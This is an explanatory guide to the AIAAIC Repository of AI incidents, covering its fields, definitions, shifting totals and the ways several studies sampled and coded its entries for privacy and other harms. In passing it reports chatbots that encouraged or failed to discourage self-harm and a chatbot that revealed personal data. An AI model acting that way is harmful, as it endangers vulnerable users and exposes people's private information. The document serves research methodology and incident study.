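# Using the AIAAIC Repository as evidence in research and policy

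## What the AIAAIC Repository records

The AIAAIC Repository is a public collection of cases in which artificial intelligence, an algorithm or an automated system did harm or drew public criticism. AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, and is also the name of the UK-based initiative that runs the repository. Writers sometimes expand the acronym incorrectly; *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) gives "AI, Algorithmic, and Autonomous Incident Classification". Each entry describes one case in a short summary, carries labels that the repository's editors attach, and links to the news reports and other public sources behind it.

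Charlie Pownall started the repository in June 2019, and the AI Incident Database's *Related Work* page lists it under his name. According to the description in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began as a private project for understanding the reputational risks of AI. It later became an open resource, independent of government and industry, which researchers, teachers, journalists and policymakers now use. The OECD does not vet the tools in its catalogue, so this description is best read as AIAAIC's own account. The repository still reflects its original focus on reputational risk, with many cases that became public and looked bad, whether or not they injured anyone.

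Two other collections appear alongside AIAAIC in many studies. The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, also depends on public submissions and human editors, but each incident in it is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. It held 1,460 incidents in early 2026, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor (AIM) gathers news reports automatically and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated items. It held far more, 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, perhaps partly because late articles about one event can become separate records.

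### One entry, field by field

Entry AIAAIC1449 has the headline "Adobe trained Firefly AI model on competitor images". Firefly is Adobe's image generator. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found the entry by filtering the public spreadsheet for cases that occurred in 2024 and had "Global" as their country. They also listed the spreadsheet's eighteen columns, six of which (number, headline, description, date, deployer and developer) had a counterpart in the AIID.

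The date of occurrence needs the most care. The Adobe case is dated only "2024". *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which collected AI incidents involving children, found that AIAAIC gave only a year of occurrence, and in one record a range of several years. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) needed more precise dates to compare incidents with company filings. Where a record gave only a year or month, it used the earliest cited news report from that period, which refined 528 of 929 such dates. Across all its data, which also came from AIID and AIM, the listed date fell a median of 117 days after the harm began, and in a quarter of cases the lag was 485 days or more. A plot of entries by year is therefore likely to put some in the wrong year. A separate "Released" column gives another year, so a study has to specify which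 of the two it uses.

The country column records either where a case originated or where it mainly had its effects. Adobe is an American company, but its entry is filed under "Global". In May 2024, Agarwal and Nene counted 424 of 905 incidents labelled "USA" alone, 26 labelled "USA; Global" and 21 labelled "Global". A filter for the exact value "USA" would miss the Adobe case and the 26 labelled "USA; Global".

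Sector labels also depend on editorial judgment. An editor could reasonably put an image generator under technology, because a technology company makes it, or under media and arts, because people in that field use it. In the same count, media, entertainment, sports and arts was the largest group, with 193 incidents, followed by automotive with 86 and politics with 75.

The next columns give the system's name, technology, purpose, developer and deployer. In the list of fields in Turri and Dzombak's *Why We Need to Know More* (2022), AIAAIC had a single column for "Operator(s)"; two years later it had separate ones for developer and deployer. Allmendinger and colleagues told their coders to work out developers and deployers from the articles and not to copy them from the databases, whose definitions differ from the legal ones the study needed. They also warned that when someone has misused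 a system, the purpose field often holds the misuser's aim, so a voice generator used by a fraudster might have fraud as its purpose.

Four kinds of label describe why a case matters. The media trigger is whatever brought the case into the news. The issue label names the concern at stake, such as privacy. Agarwal and Nene saw the Adobe case as raising a question of ethical practice and possible copyright infringement. The transparency label records a kind of secrecy or opacity around the system or its governance. Harm labels come in two columns, external and internal.

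Agarwal and Nene noted that AIAAIC does not record who suffered the harm in the way the AIID does, and that neither database holds enough information to judge how severe an incident was. AIAAIC also records little about technical causes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compared several incident collections to study failures of AI agents, which are systems that act through tools and delegated permissions. AIAAIC's core fields did not explicitly cover how agents fail, though an incident's summary may describe it.

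For many research purposes, the repository's links are more useful than its labels. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,705 news articles from AIAAIC, AIID and AIM and used a language model to extract how companies, courts and regulators had responded. They got usable answers from 6,893 of the articles, with more detail than any label in the spreadsheet would have given them. However, researchers who work this way miss whatever the journalist left out.

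### Incidents, controversies and issues

AIAAIC defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event (or 'trigger')" that has become public and amounts to "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" (quoted in Agarwal and Nene). Jiao and colleagues cite a case from AIAAIC that clearly meets this definition. In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police arrived and handcuffed the student.

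In the Adobe case, the company trained a model in a certain way over some period, the practice came to light, and people objected. Nothing comparable happened on any one day. The case is closer to a controversy, or an "issue", the term used in some counts of the repository. The plainest reading is that an issue is a dispute or standing concern about a system, with no single disruptive event at its centre, and that the word "sudden" excludes it from the definition of an incident.

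The distinction is hard to apply in practice. Agarwal and Nene used the Adobe entry as one of six sample incidents, then doubted whether it and two of the others were incidents. One of those two concerned OpenAI scraping YouTube to train GPT-4. The other concerned scientific journals that had published papers with AI-generated introductions. They judged that this entry failed the OECD's definition, which requires actual harm or an infringement of human rights. A reader who sees the phrase "AIAAIC incidents" in a paper should check whether the paper separates the two types or uses the word for every entry.

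Confusingly, AIAAIC also uses "issue" as the heading of the spreadsheet column for the concern at stake, so an incident can have an issue label. In the AIID, an issue is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. The Adobe case does not clearly fit that definition, since the training had already taken place.

### How a case gets in, and what happens to it afterwards

Anyone may propose a case, but AIAAIC does not pay for submissions. Submitters use the online form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, to provide an email address, their real name, a brief description and the time when the matter happened or escalated. AIAAIC treats the report as confidential and reviews it against the criteria in its user guide before publishing anything. It says it is particularly interested in cases with demonstrable harm and cases in which real or perceived secrecy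 about a system helped to cause a backlash. This is a reasonable editorial policy for a transparency project, but it means that the collection is not designed to be a representative sample of AI failures.

Agarwal and Nene submitted one incident to AIAAIC and another to the AIID to see how the two procedures worked. Their main concern was that people review and label incidents by hand, so an entry can reflect the knowledge and biases of whoever handled it. Outsiders can do little to check this for AIAAIC, which does not publish contributors' details. The AIID does show who submitted each incident, and Agarwal and Nene found that four individuals had supplied about half of the total. AIAAIC had submitted 25. The two databases are therefore not independent sources, and a case that appears in both may have passed from one to the other.

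Editors add to and revise entries after publication, and readers can send AIAAIC suggestions or complaints. When Agarwal and Nene compared the two databases, the AIID offered weekly snapshots for download, while AIAAIC offered a Google Sheet. Two researchers who copy a live sheet a year apart will have different data even if they apply identical filters. Researchers whose study may need repeating should keep a copy of the sheet they used and publish the date they copied it.

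### Who may use the data

According to the spreadsheet's front page in July 2024, AIAAIC let anyone use, copy, adapt and redistribute the repository's data under linked terms, but reserved impact data and topic collections for premium members. Agarwal and Nene encountered the same restriction and described it as covering harm data. According to AIAAIC's website text, as reposted in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, everyone could filter by location, industry, technology, system and type of transparency, but only members could filter by impact.

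How easily a study can be repeated depends on which columns it used. If it selected entries by issue, sector or country and then drew on the linked articles, the public sheet is enough, except where links have died or entries have been revised. If it counted AIAAIC's own harm labels, a second team needs membership or has to code the harms again, and the new codes may not match the old ones. AIAAIC can change its terms, so the terms that apply are those posted on the day the data is copied. Researchers have continued to use the repository. Allmendinger and colleagues worked from it as of 8 September 2026 and released their combined corpus under a Creative Commons licence.

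### Why the totals disagree

The repository held over 850 entries in 2022 and 1,049 in August 2023. Agarwal and Nene counted 905 on 5 May 2024. By September 2024 the repository held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues, a total of 1,420. The figure of 905 probably covers only incidents, which is consistent with the 1,009 incidents a few months later, and the two earlier figures probably cover entries of every type. If all the totals covered the same types of entry, the repository would have lost 144 entries in nine months and then gained 515 in four, which almost certainly did not happen.

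Entry numbers also don't reliably show how many entries the repository holds. Number 1449 was already in the sheet when Agarwal and Nene drew their sample, yet the repository had only 1,420 entries in September 2024. Some numbers presumably belong to entries that AIAAIC merged, withdrew or left out of the count. Undated figures are even less reliable. Popchanovska and colleagues associate AIAAIC's taxonomy of harms with "over 2,000 real-world incidents", which matches none of the dated totals.

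The most recent figure, from September 2026, is 2,872 incidents since the start of 2016, which Allmendinger and colleagues reached by combining AIAAIC with the AIID and removing duplicates. Subtracting the AIID's 1,460 leaves about 1,400 that only AIAAIC holds. This is a crude estimate, because the AIID kept growing after the 1,460 were counted and also contains older cases. It also leaves out every incident that the two share.

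### What people use it for

Most published uses fall into three groups. Some researchers take cases from the repository, as Lee and colleagues did for their study of AI privacy risks. Lambros and Wilson (2026) checked an expert ranking of security risks against 6,639 labelled incidents, 342 of them from AIAAIC, in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. They remarked that the AIAAIC material reads like journalism, whereas the rest, from software vulnerability databases, reads like engineering. Other researchers build categories from the entries. AIAAIC's own harm taxonomy was developed this way, as was the classification of privacy and ethical incidents in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025). Others cite the number of entries as a fact about the world, as the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, has done.

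| Use | What the user takes from the repository | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Source of cases | Selected entries and the articles behind them | Lee and colleagues on privacy; Jiao and colleagues, with 141 of their 1,331 child-related incidents; Lambros and Wilson |
| Basis for a taxonomy | The range of harms, causes and circumstances across many entries | AIAAIC's harm taxonomy; *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* |
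| Statistic | The number of entries, usually per year | The AI Index |

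## Selecting and screening incidents: the study of AI privacy risks

Anyone who takes cases from the repository has to decide which entries to read, and the obvious first step is to filter by label. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this for privacy in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, then checked what the filter had missed. They wanted to know how AI changes a product's privacy risks, and they chose documented incidents because there was so much speculation about AI. Their paper describes the method in enough detail for a reader to test the sample.

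### From 1,049 entries to 321

The snapshot dates from 16 August 2023 and holds 1,049 entries. Of these, 364 had a privacy label, which editors could attach under either issues or transparency. Two coders read the linked sources for all 364 and discussed each case. They kept an entry if it involved technology said to use AI, machine learning or some other algorithmic approach. The technology also had to be deployed to real users and put their privacy at risk. The coders dropped 21 entries that did not involve AI, such as virtual-reality applications, and 33 that involved no privacy risk, such as disputes over bias or copyright, leaving 310.

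Those two groups account for all 54 exclusions, so the deployment test apparently removed nothing. The test seems to have been loose, since the paper's examples include a research model that guessed sexual orientation from photographs and a facial recognition system for football stadiums that the Italian government was about to introduce. Both are reasonable entries in a collection that includes controversies, but a study of harm to actual users would need a stricter test.

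Lee and colleagues then drew a random sample of 69 (10%) of the 685 entries without a privacy label and screened them in the same way. Eleven (15.9%) also involved privacy risks. Adding these to the 310 gave the 321 incidents that the study analysed.

### What the privacy label misses

Precision and recall measure how well a label works as a filter. Precision is the share of labelled entries that belong to the subject, and recall is the share of all entries on the subject that have the label. The paper doesn't report these measures, but they can be calculated from its counts.

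Precision is 310 out of 364, or about 85%. Of the remaining entries, the 33 with no privacy risk (9% of the 364) look mislabelled by the editors. Others, such as data leaks that had nothing to do with AI, may still be privacy matters and dropped out only because the study was about AI.

Recall can only be estimated, because the coders did not read 616 of the 685 unlabelled entries. If 15.9% of the 685 involve AI privacy risks, about 109 relevant entries lacked the label. Adding the 310 relevant entries that had it gives a total of about 419, and a recall of 74%. A researcher who filtered on the label alone would probably have missed about a quarter of the relevant entries. The coders added the eleven they found, but about 98 presumably remained among the unread entries.

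A sample of 69 is small, however. The 95% interval on 11 out of 69 (by Wilson's method) runs from about 9% to 26%, which means between 63 and 180 missed entries and a recall of between 63% and 83%. Had the coders read 200 unlabelled entries and found the same rate, the recall range would have narrowed to about 68–80%. These figures apply only to one label in one snapshot, so researchers who filter on a different label need to draw their own sample of the entries it leaves out.

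### Checking against a second database

Lee and colleagues considered using the AIID as well but decided against it because AIAAIC seemed to cover most of its privacy incidents. On the day of the snapshot, 151 AIID incidents contained the word "privacy". The researchers picked 50 at random and read them. Twenty were out of scope, either because they did not concern an AI product (some were government policies) or because they had no direct connection with privacy. AIAAIC included 17 of the remaining 30 and lacked the other 13.

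The paper gives the missing share as 26%, or 13 of 50 incidents. But 20 of the 50 were irrelevant and should not be in the denominator, because they don't measure coverage. Of the 30 relevant incidents, 43% were missing and AIAAIC held 57%, though with so few cases the true share it held could be anywhere from 39% to 73%. The keyword search could also miss relevant incidents, such as an AIID incident about facial recognition that never used the word "privacy".

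In a further check, the researchers collected 15 AI privacy incidents from social media, academic literature and other sources. AIAAIC held 13 of them and the AIID only five. This is good evidence that AIAAIC was the better single source for the study, but weaker evidence that it is nearly complete, because incidents found this way are likely to be well known, and databases tend to hold well-known incidents.

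### Why two news-based databases agree

Even the 57% may overstate AIAAIC's coverage, because both databases rely heavily on the news. Suppose that 1,000 incidents happen, newspapers report 100 of them, and two databases each independently pick up 60 of those 100. On average, 36 incidents will be in both, so each database will hold 60% of what the other holds. Each has found only 6% of all incidents, but the overlap could easily be read as showing that each had found 60%.

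Epidemiologists face this problem in capture–recapture, a method that uses the overlap between two lists of patients to estimate how many patients both lists missed. If being on one list makes a case more likely to be on the other, the estimated total is too low and both lists look more complete than they are. According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, testing for such dependence always requires at least one additional source. The OECD's AIM, the obvious third source for AI incidents, is also built from news reports.

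A source of a different kind is much more useful, as research on killings by US police has shown. Several organisations had compiled databases of these deaths from news reports, and earlier comparisons had found nearly identical cases in them. The databases could have been almost complete, or they could all have missed the same deaths. Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, matched one of the databases, compiled by *The Guardian*, against death certificates for 2015. They estimated that the newspaper's list held 93% of the deaths and the official statistics only 45%. Comparing the news-based databases with each other could not have shown that the list was this complete. Even the list and the death certificates were not fully independent, since journalists and coroners both rely on information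 from the police.

AI privacy incidents have no equivalent of the death certificate and are much easier to overlook than killings. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* sets out the steps by which an incident reaches a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and then the database's editors have to find the report and judge it to be in scope. Losses compound across these six steps. If half of the remaining incidents were lost at each step, fewer than two in a hundred would reach the database.

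Many privacy incidents are never reported because the people affected do not know about them. In 2022, a Californian artist discovered that LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators, included photographs she believed were from her private medical record. The case became public because she found the pictures. Anyone else whose records are in the dataset would not know to report it unless they had also looked.

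The same framework paper shows how large the gap can be, though its example concerns a different harm and uses AIID and AIM rather than AIAAIC. It estimated that in 2025 chatbots encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million conversations with US users. For the same year, it found six individual cases in AIID and, after removing duplicates and general trend stories, three in AIM. The units differ because most of those conversations would not count as incidents, and the estimate extends OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots. Still, two databases can contain similarly small numbers of cases and both greatly understate the scale of the problem.

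News coverage also affects which companies' incidents enter the databases. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. In their data, OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. Some of this difference must be real, since companies with hundreds of millions of users have more opportunities to do harm, but the databases cannot show how much. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which studied the AIID, found that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the database, almost all of them through English-language reports. It also found that the number of articles attached to an incident is a poor measure of public interest, because often one prolific submitter had added them all. One such submitter described stopping when new articles added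 nothing or when time ran out. Researchers should therefore not weight incidents by their number of links.

### Coding the risks

To see what AI had changed, Lee and colleagues compared incidents against a privacy taxonomy from before modern AI, published by the legal scholar Daniel Solove in 2006. It covers the collection, processing and dissemination of data and invasions of personal life. For each incident, they identified which of Solove's risks were present and how AI had affected them. AI *created* a risk if its capabilities or requirements fundamentally enabled it, as with deepfake pornography. AI *exacerbated* a risk if it was not the root cause but increased the risk's scale, scope, frequency or intensity. Otherwise, the coders judged that AI had not meaningfully changed the risk. One such case was Luca, a German contact-tracing app whose location data police used to look for witnesses,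 which would have been just as troubling without AI.

The first author built the codebook on 132 cases, and a second coder then coded the same cases independently. After settling their disagreements, the two separately coded another 65. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One coder did the remaining 124. The kappa covers only which risks were present. The two coders settled AI's role in each incident through discussion, so that judgment has no comparable measure of reliability.

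The researchers revised Solove's categories as they worked. They merged appropriation, the use of someone's identity for another's ends, with distortion because the two always appeared together. They also added a category for systems that infer character or preferences from a face or voice, and named it after the discredited sciences of phrenology and physiognomy. The final list had twelve risks, and one incident could involve several.

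| Risk | Incidents | Effect of AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 150 | Worsened in 134 | A South Korean plan to screen travellers, based on photographs of over 100 million foreign nationals |
| Identification | 124 | Created new forms | Clearview AI's claim to recognise partly hidden faces |
| Aggregation (combining data to infer more) | 49 | Created new forms | An Argentine model that predicted teenage pregnancy from names and addresses |
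| Phrenology and physiognomy | 27 | Created | The model that guessed sexual orientation from photographs |
| Secondary use | 39 | Worsened in 33 | A service for detecting age, sex and race, built with OkCupid dating photographs |
| Exclusion (no notice or control) | 149 | Worsened in 73 | The artist's medical photographs in LAION-5B |
| Insecurity | 17 | Worsened in 5 | Lee Luda, a chatbot that revealed names and addresses from its training data |
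| Exposure (of what people normally conceal) | 17 | Created new forms | Software that "undresses" people in pictures |
| Distortion | 20 | Created new forms | Cloned celebrity voices making racist remarks |
| Disclosure (improper sharing) | 45 | Created in 14, worsened in 14 | UK health records of 1.6 million patients, shared with Google to develop a kidney model |
| Increased accessibility | 23 | Worsened | A public research dataset of almost 70,000 OkCupid users |
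| Intrusion | 160 | Worsened in 154 | Ring doorbells that record the neighbours |

The paper's main result is that AI created or exacerbated the privacy risk in 298 of the 321 incidents (93%). An incident counts towards this total if AI changed any one of its risks. The share is lower when each risk is counted separately. Of the 820 risks in the table, AI made no meaningful difference to at least 133 (16%). For exclusion, it made no difference in just over half of the cases.

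The 93% figure is probably also partly due to the source. Journalists are more likely to write about a privacy failure as an AI story when the AI is what made it alarming. An ordinary data breach at a company that happens to use AI may never reach an AI incident database.

### New types of risk and missing cases

The researchers knew that their sample had gaps but argued that the missed cases showed nothing new. All the risks in the eleven unlabelled entries had already appeared in labelled ones, so the researchers judged that the analysis had reached saturation, the point at which further cases stop adding categories. The 13 AIID incidents that AIAAIC lacked, and the two missing from the outside list, also resembled cases already in the repository.

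This is a fair defence for a list of types, though eleven cases are weak evidence on their own. If a thirteenth type of risk made up 24% of the missed entries, or about 26 entries, a random sample of eleven would still miss it about one time in twenty. Pooling the missed cases from all three checks gives a sample of 26, which would miss a type that made up about 11% of entries equally often, if one ignores that the cases came from different places, so a rare type could still have gone unnoticed.

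The larger problem is that all three checks relied on incidents that had already become public. They can show that the list covers publicised incidents, but they say little about risks that seldom become public. Lee and colleagues found no incidents for four of Solove's categories: interrogation, blackmail, breach of confidentiality and decisional interference, which means unwanted influence over a person's choices. They treated these as possible future additions and described the taxonomy as a living structure. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026), which extends an established method for analysing privacy threats, has since added to its own list interference with personal decision-making, which is very close to decisional interference.

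Saturation does not support the frequencies. The counts in the table describe only the sample, so they do not show that half of all AI privacy incidents involve intrusion. Each of the eleven unlabelled entries represents about ten in the repository but is counted once. If three of the eleven involved distortion, perhaps because editors tend to file deepfakes under other labels, proper weighting would raise distortion from 20 incidents out of 321 (6%) to about 47 out of 419 (11%), without any new type of risk appearing. Correcting for incidents that never reached the news would require information that neither database has. The snapshot also dates from less than a year after ChatGPT's launch, so its 20 cases of distortion are a poor guide to the present.

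### What others have built on the taxonomy

The study has been influential mainly for its list of risks, which is the part that the sample supports best. Later accounts have sometimes overstated its evidence. *Shaping the future*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), called the 321 incidents "fact-checked", but the coders had read the linked sources to decide whether each case was relevant, not to establish whether the reports were true.

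The most developed application is *Privy* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a tool from the same research group that helps product teams without privacy expertise write a privacy impact assessment. Users describe a product, work out what its AI does and what data it needs, choose the most important of the twelve risks and propose remedies. The risk definitions link to incidents from AIAAIC. One of the tool's two versions offers suggestions from a language model, and the other is a plain worksheet.

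Twenty-four practitioners tested the tool on either an AI meeting assistant or a feature for choosing who sees a social media post, and half used each version. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the results without knowing which version had produced them. The 72 risks the practitioners identified averaged 4.6 for relevance and 5.0 for severity on a six-point scale. The remedies averaged 3.9 for how effectively they addressed the risks. The language-model version scored higher on every measure of quality.

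Both groups used the taxonomy, so the experiment shows what the language model added but not how much the taxonomy itself helped. A comparison with practitioners who had no taxonomy, or a different one, would show that.

*PriMod4AI* (2026), which uses a language model to find privacy threats across the life of an AI system, also lists the taxonomy among its sources. Such tools don't depend on the incident counts, so flaws in the frequencies affect them little, but a missing category matters more. For example, practitioners in the Privy experiment had to pick their three risks from the taxonomy's twelve, none of which obviously covers a meeting assistant that steers people's decisions.

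## Classifying harms, causes and sectors

After choosing incidents, researchers have to classify them, and the classification rules can change the results as much as the choice of sample. They can apply existing categories or derive new ones from the cases. They can code what happened, the harm it caused or why it happened, and allow one code per incident or several. They also need a rule for cases where press reports leave out information needed for coding.

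### AIAAIC's harm taxonomy

Most earlier lists of AI harms were written for policymakers, developers or AI specialists. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, argued that these lists reflected their makers' goals, used inconsistent names and definitions, and soon went out of date. AIAAIC also wanted a new list because its repository had passed 1,500 entries and was becoming hard to manage with its existing labels. Pownall, the repository's founder, is one of the paper's sixteen authors.

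More than 25 volunteers joined the working group, which began in June 2023. They surveyed about 50 users of the repository, reviewed existing taxonomies and human rights charters, and sent a first version of their taxonomy to outside experts. They then tested it on repository entries, some picked at random and others because they were clearly different from one another. They made over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents in nine rounds between February and April 2024. When members classified an incident differently, the group reviewed and adapted the definitions.

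The result has nine harm types, divided into 69 specific harms.

| Harm type | Specific harms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4 | Impersonation or identity theft; loss of copyright |
| Physical | 4 | Bodily injury; property damage |
| Psychological | 11 | Addiction; harassment |
| Reputational | 2 | Defamation; loss of trust |
| Financial and business | 7 | Loss of earnings; monopolisation |
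| Human rights and civil liberties | 11 | Discrimination; privacy loss |
| Societal and cultural | 15 | Job losses; degraded information |
| Political and economic | 7 | Electoral interference; concentration of power |
| Environmental | 8 | Carbon emissions; excessive water consumption |

A coder can assign several specific harms to one incident, including several of the same type, and marks each as actual or potential. A harm is actual if the public sources explicitly state it occurred, and potential if they suggest it is reasonably likely. The taxonomy leaves out causes, so a coder records the same harm whether a system malfunctioned or someone misused it.

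Thirty-nine incidents is a small number for testing 69 categories, and the rarer harms probably came up very little. The paper also acknowledges that nobody outside the working group had tried the taxonomy. It describes the taxonomy as a first version, with later changes expected to affect the specific harms more than the nine types.

### Coding one incident

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, by Hilda Hadan and colleagues, describes a case from the repository that illustrates what the coder has to decide. A shop's facial recognition system identified a woman as a banned shoplifter. She showed three forms of photo identification, but staff still accused her of theft and asked her to leave.

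The coder first checks whether the case is in scope. It is, because the use of an automated system damaged a third party. The coder then compares the facts with the definitions under each harm type.

Defamation, listed under reputational harm, covers the use of technology to create false perceptions about a person. It is an actual harm here because staff took the woman for a thief after the match. Dignity loss, listed under human rights, includes disrespect shown to an individual and is also an actual harm in this case.

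Discrimination is harder to code because it requires unfair treatment based on a characteristic such as race or gender. Hadan and colleagues cite this case as an example of facial recognition unfairly targeting women or ethnic minorities. But one wrong match is not enough to establish why the system failed, so "potential" is the safer code. Loss of liberty does not apply, since nobody arrested or detained her.

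A face scan that stays inside the shop fits privacy loss poorly, because the definition refers to "unwarranted exposure" of someone's private life or personal data, with cyberattacks and doxxing as examples. Under psychological harm, trauma has to be severe and lasting, and nothing in the account supports that. Anxiety is likely enough to count as a potential harm. The remaining types do not apply.

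That gives two actual harms and two potential ones. Another careful coder might add privacy loss, or drop defamation because only a few people heard the accusation. Either change would alter the number of harms recorded for the incident, and across hundreds of entries, such choices could affect which type of harm looks most common.

### Measuring agreement between coders

The working group's software measured such differences with Krippendorff's alpha, which it calculated for each incident:

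alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha scores can be interpreted like those of Cohen's kappa, which Lee and colleagues used. Kappa compares only two coders, but alpha can be used with any number of coders and with missing data.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare harms. Suppose two coders each find environmental harm in two of 100 incidents, with no incident in common. They agree on 96 incidents, but their alpha is about zero because they never agree on a case of environmental harm.

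Abercrombie and colleagues expected the average alpha to rise towards 1 as the taxonomy improved, but they published no values, so readers can't tell which harms caused the most disagreement. Even a high alpha would have been limited evidence that other people could apply the definitions consistently, because the coders had helped write them and had revised them on the same incidents. A better test would have new coders apply the finished definitions to entries the group had never discussed.

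### Categories for a narrower subject

A general taxonomy can be too coarse for a study of one technology. Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024), in *Not My Voice!*, examined 35 incidents from 2019 to 2023 involving synthetic speech generators. They drew on AIAAIC, the AIID, the OECD's monitor and an internal database, so their results describe the combined sample. They began with categories from existing taxonomies but could not combine them into a scheme that captured what was distinctive about these incidents.

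They solved this by coding the people involved as well as the harm. Someone affected by a speech generator may be its subject, interact with it, suffer because of it or be excluded from it. Others create or deploy the system, with or without intending harm.

Swatting shows why this helps. Anonymous callers used synthetic voices to report fake bomb threats and send police to schools, hospitals and homes. The police interacted with the voice and were deceived by it, but could then injure people, which made them both victims and responsible parties. The people whose homes they entered had never heard the voice. A code for bodily injury alone would not have recorded these different roles.

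The researchers identified five recurring patterns: swatting, companies cloning voice actors, people recreating the voices of the dead, fraud against consumers, and fake recordings of politicians. Some rest on very few cases. Swatting has one entry in their list, though it covers many attacks. Consumer fraud has two, and in both a journalist had cloned their own voice to test a security system, so no fraud took place. The patterns are useful for showing how harm can arise, but not for estimating how often it does.

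The finer categories also make comparison harder. AIAAIC's taxonomy groups impersonation with identity theft. Hutiri and colleagues separate them and add "identity hijack", in which a company takes someone's voice for its qualities, regardless of whose it is. The distinction is useful because a voice actor with a bad contract and a bank customer facing a fraudster need different remedies, but anyone comparing the results with AIAAIC's has to merge or recode the categories first.

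### Causes and responsible parties

Hadan and colleagues took their whole sample from AIAAIC, starting with 622 entries dated 2023 or 2024 and keeping the 210 that had privacy or ethics labels. After removing eleven duplicates and three speculative cases and adding six new entries, they had 202. They also checked 20 entries without either label and found that 12 fitted their definitions, so more relevant cases probably lacked the labels than had them.

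The researchers decided in advance to record each incident's type, cause, responsible party, source of disclosure and consequence, but derived many of the categories from the cases. Two coders independently coded every entry in weekly batches, then met to settle their differences. This should make the final codes consistent, but the paper gives no agreement score, so it is unclear how often the coders differed before they met. Researchers who use this method can easily save their original codes and report agreement for each category.

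An incident could have several codes under one heading, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

| What they coded | Share of the 202 incidents |
|---|---|
| Stage | Application 61%; deployment 31%; training 14%; communication with users 5% |
| Cause | Organisational 58%; human 34%; technical 12%; developers' design choices 5%; governmental 4%; not stated 7% |
| Responsible party | AI systems and their developers 38%; organisations and governments using AI 29%; end users 26% |
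| Source of disclosure | Media, authorities and researchers 53%; victims and the public 38%; developers, adopters and data holders 6%; whistleblowers and ethical hackers 2%; not stated 7% |
| Consequence | Criticism or loss of trust 55%; concrete harm 45%; sanctions or corrections 37%; potential harm 5%; not stated 9% |

The most common type of incident, with 78 cases (39%), was fake or non-consensual content, such as deepfakes.

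Some of these figures partly reflect the study's design. The study only included cases that were under formal investigation or had raised significant public concern, so criticism was, unsurprisingly, the most common consequence. Hadan and colleagues interpret the 45% figure for concrete harm as a sign that the effects of AI incidents are shifting towards reputational and operational damage. But the study coded no earlier years for comparison, and a repository that collects controversies would contain many cases without concrete harm in any period.

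The causes also need careful interpretation. The researchers attributed 25 of the 28 cases in which organisations reused data for training to a lack of informed consent or transparency. Using people's data for a new purpose without asking is nearly the same as failing to get their consent, so this "cause" mostly restates the event. In another case, over 56,000 parents opposed South Korea's plan for AI-powered textbooks, and the coders gave public distrust of AI as the cause. Distrust may well explain the controversy, but it does not explain any harm the textbooks might do. When a sample mixes incidents with controversies, the codebook has to specify which of the two a cause explains.

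### What a news report can show about causes

The study gives the shoplifting case as an example of three causes: an error by the AI, possible bias and too much trust in the system. All three are plausible, but the shop might also have used a blurred photograph, set the system to accept weak matches or put the wrong person on its list. The published account is not enough to determine which of these contributed.

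*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that databases built on public reports usually lack activity logs, details of the system and information about the tools it used. It concludes that such databases support broad classification and the study of trends. Its examples are other databases, but AIAAIC relies on the same kinds of public material. Hadan and colleagues coded the text of AIAAIC's own pages rather than the original reports, so a detail could be lost when the journalist wrote the article or when an editor summarised it.

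This probably affects the ranking of causes. A journalist can read a privacy policy, report a regulator's fine or interview someone whose data a company used without permission. Very few journalists can inspect a training dataset, and only one of the 202 incidents was classed as involving a problematic dataset. Organisational causes may really be more common than technical ones, but they are also much easier to see from outside, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

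The researchers accept much of this. They say they can identify a developer's involvement but cannot untangle the internal decisions behind an incident, and they recommend combining public reports with case studies of organisations. That would give better evidence, at least about organisations that agree to be studied.

Coders can also state more clearly how much they know. According to Kumar and colleagues, one taxonomy used with the AIID distinguishes known from potential causes of failure and includes a rationale based on evidence. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) makes a related distinction between reconstructing one incident and looking for patterns across many. AIAAIC is better suited to looking for patterns. For reconstructing incidents, its entries mainly help identify cases that deserve a proper investigation.

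### When a report leaves something out

Hadan and colleagues had a "no information" code for gaps. *AI for All* (2024), a study of incidents involving diversity and inclusion, used a similar option. It manually sorted cases from AIAAIC and the AIID into related, unrelated and "more information required". The third class keeps a poorly documented case from counting as evidence either way. The study also developed a decision tree, a fixed series of questions, for examining diversity and inclusion issues.

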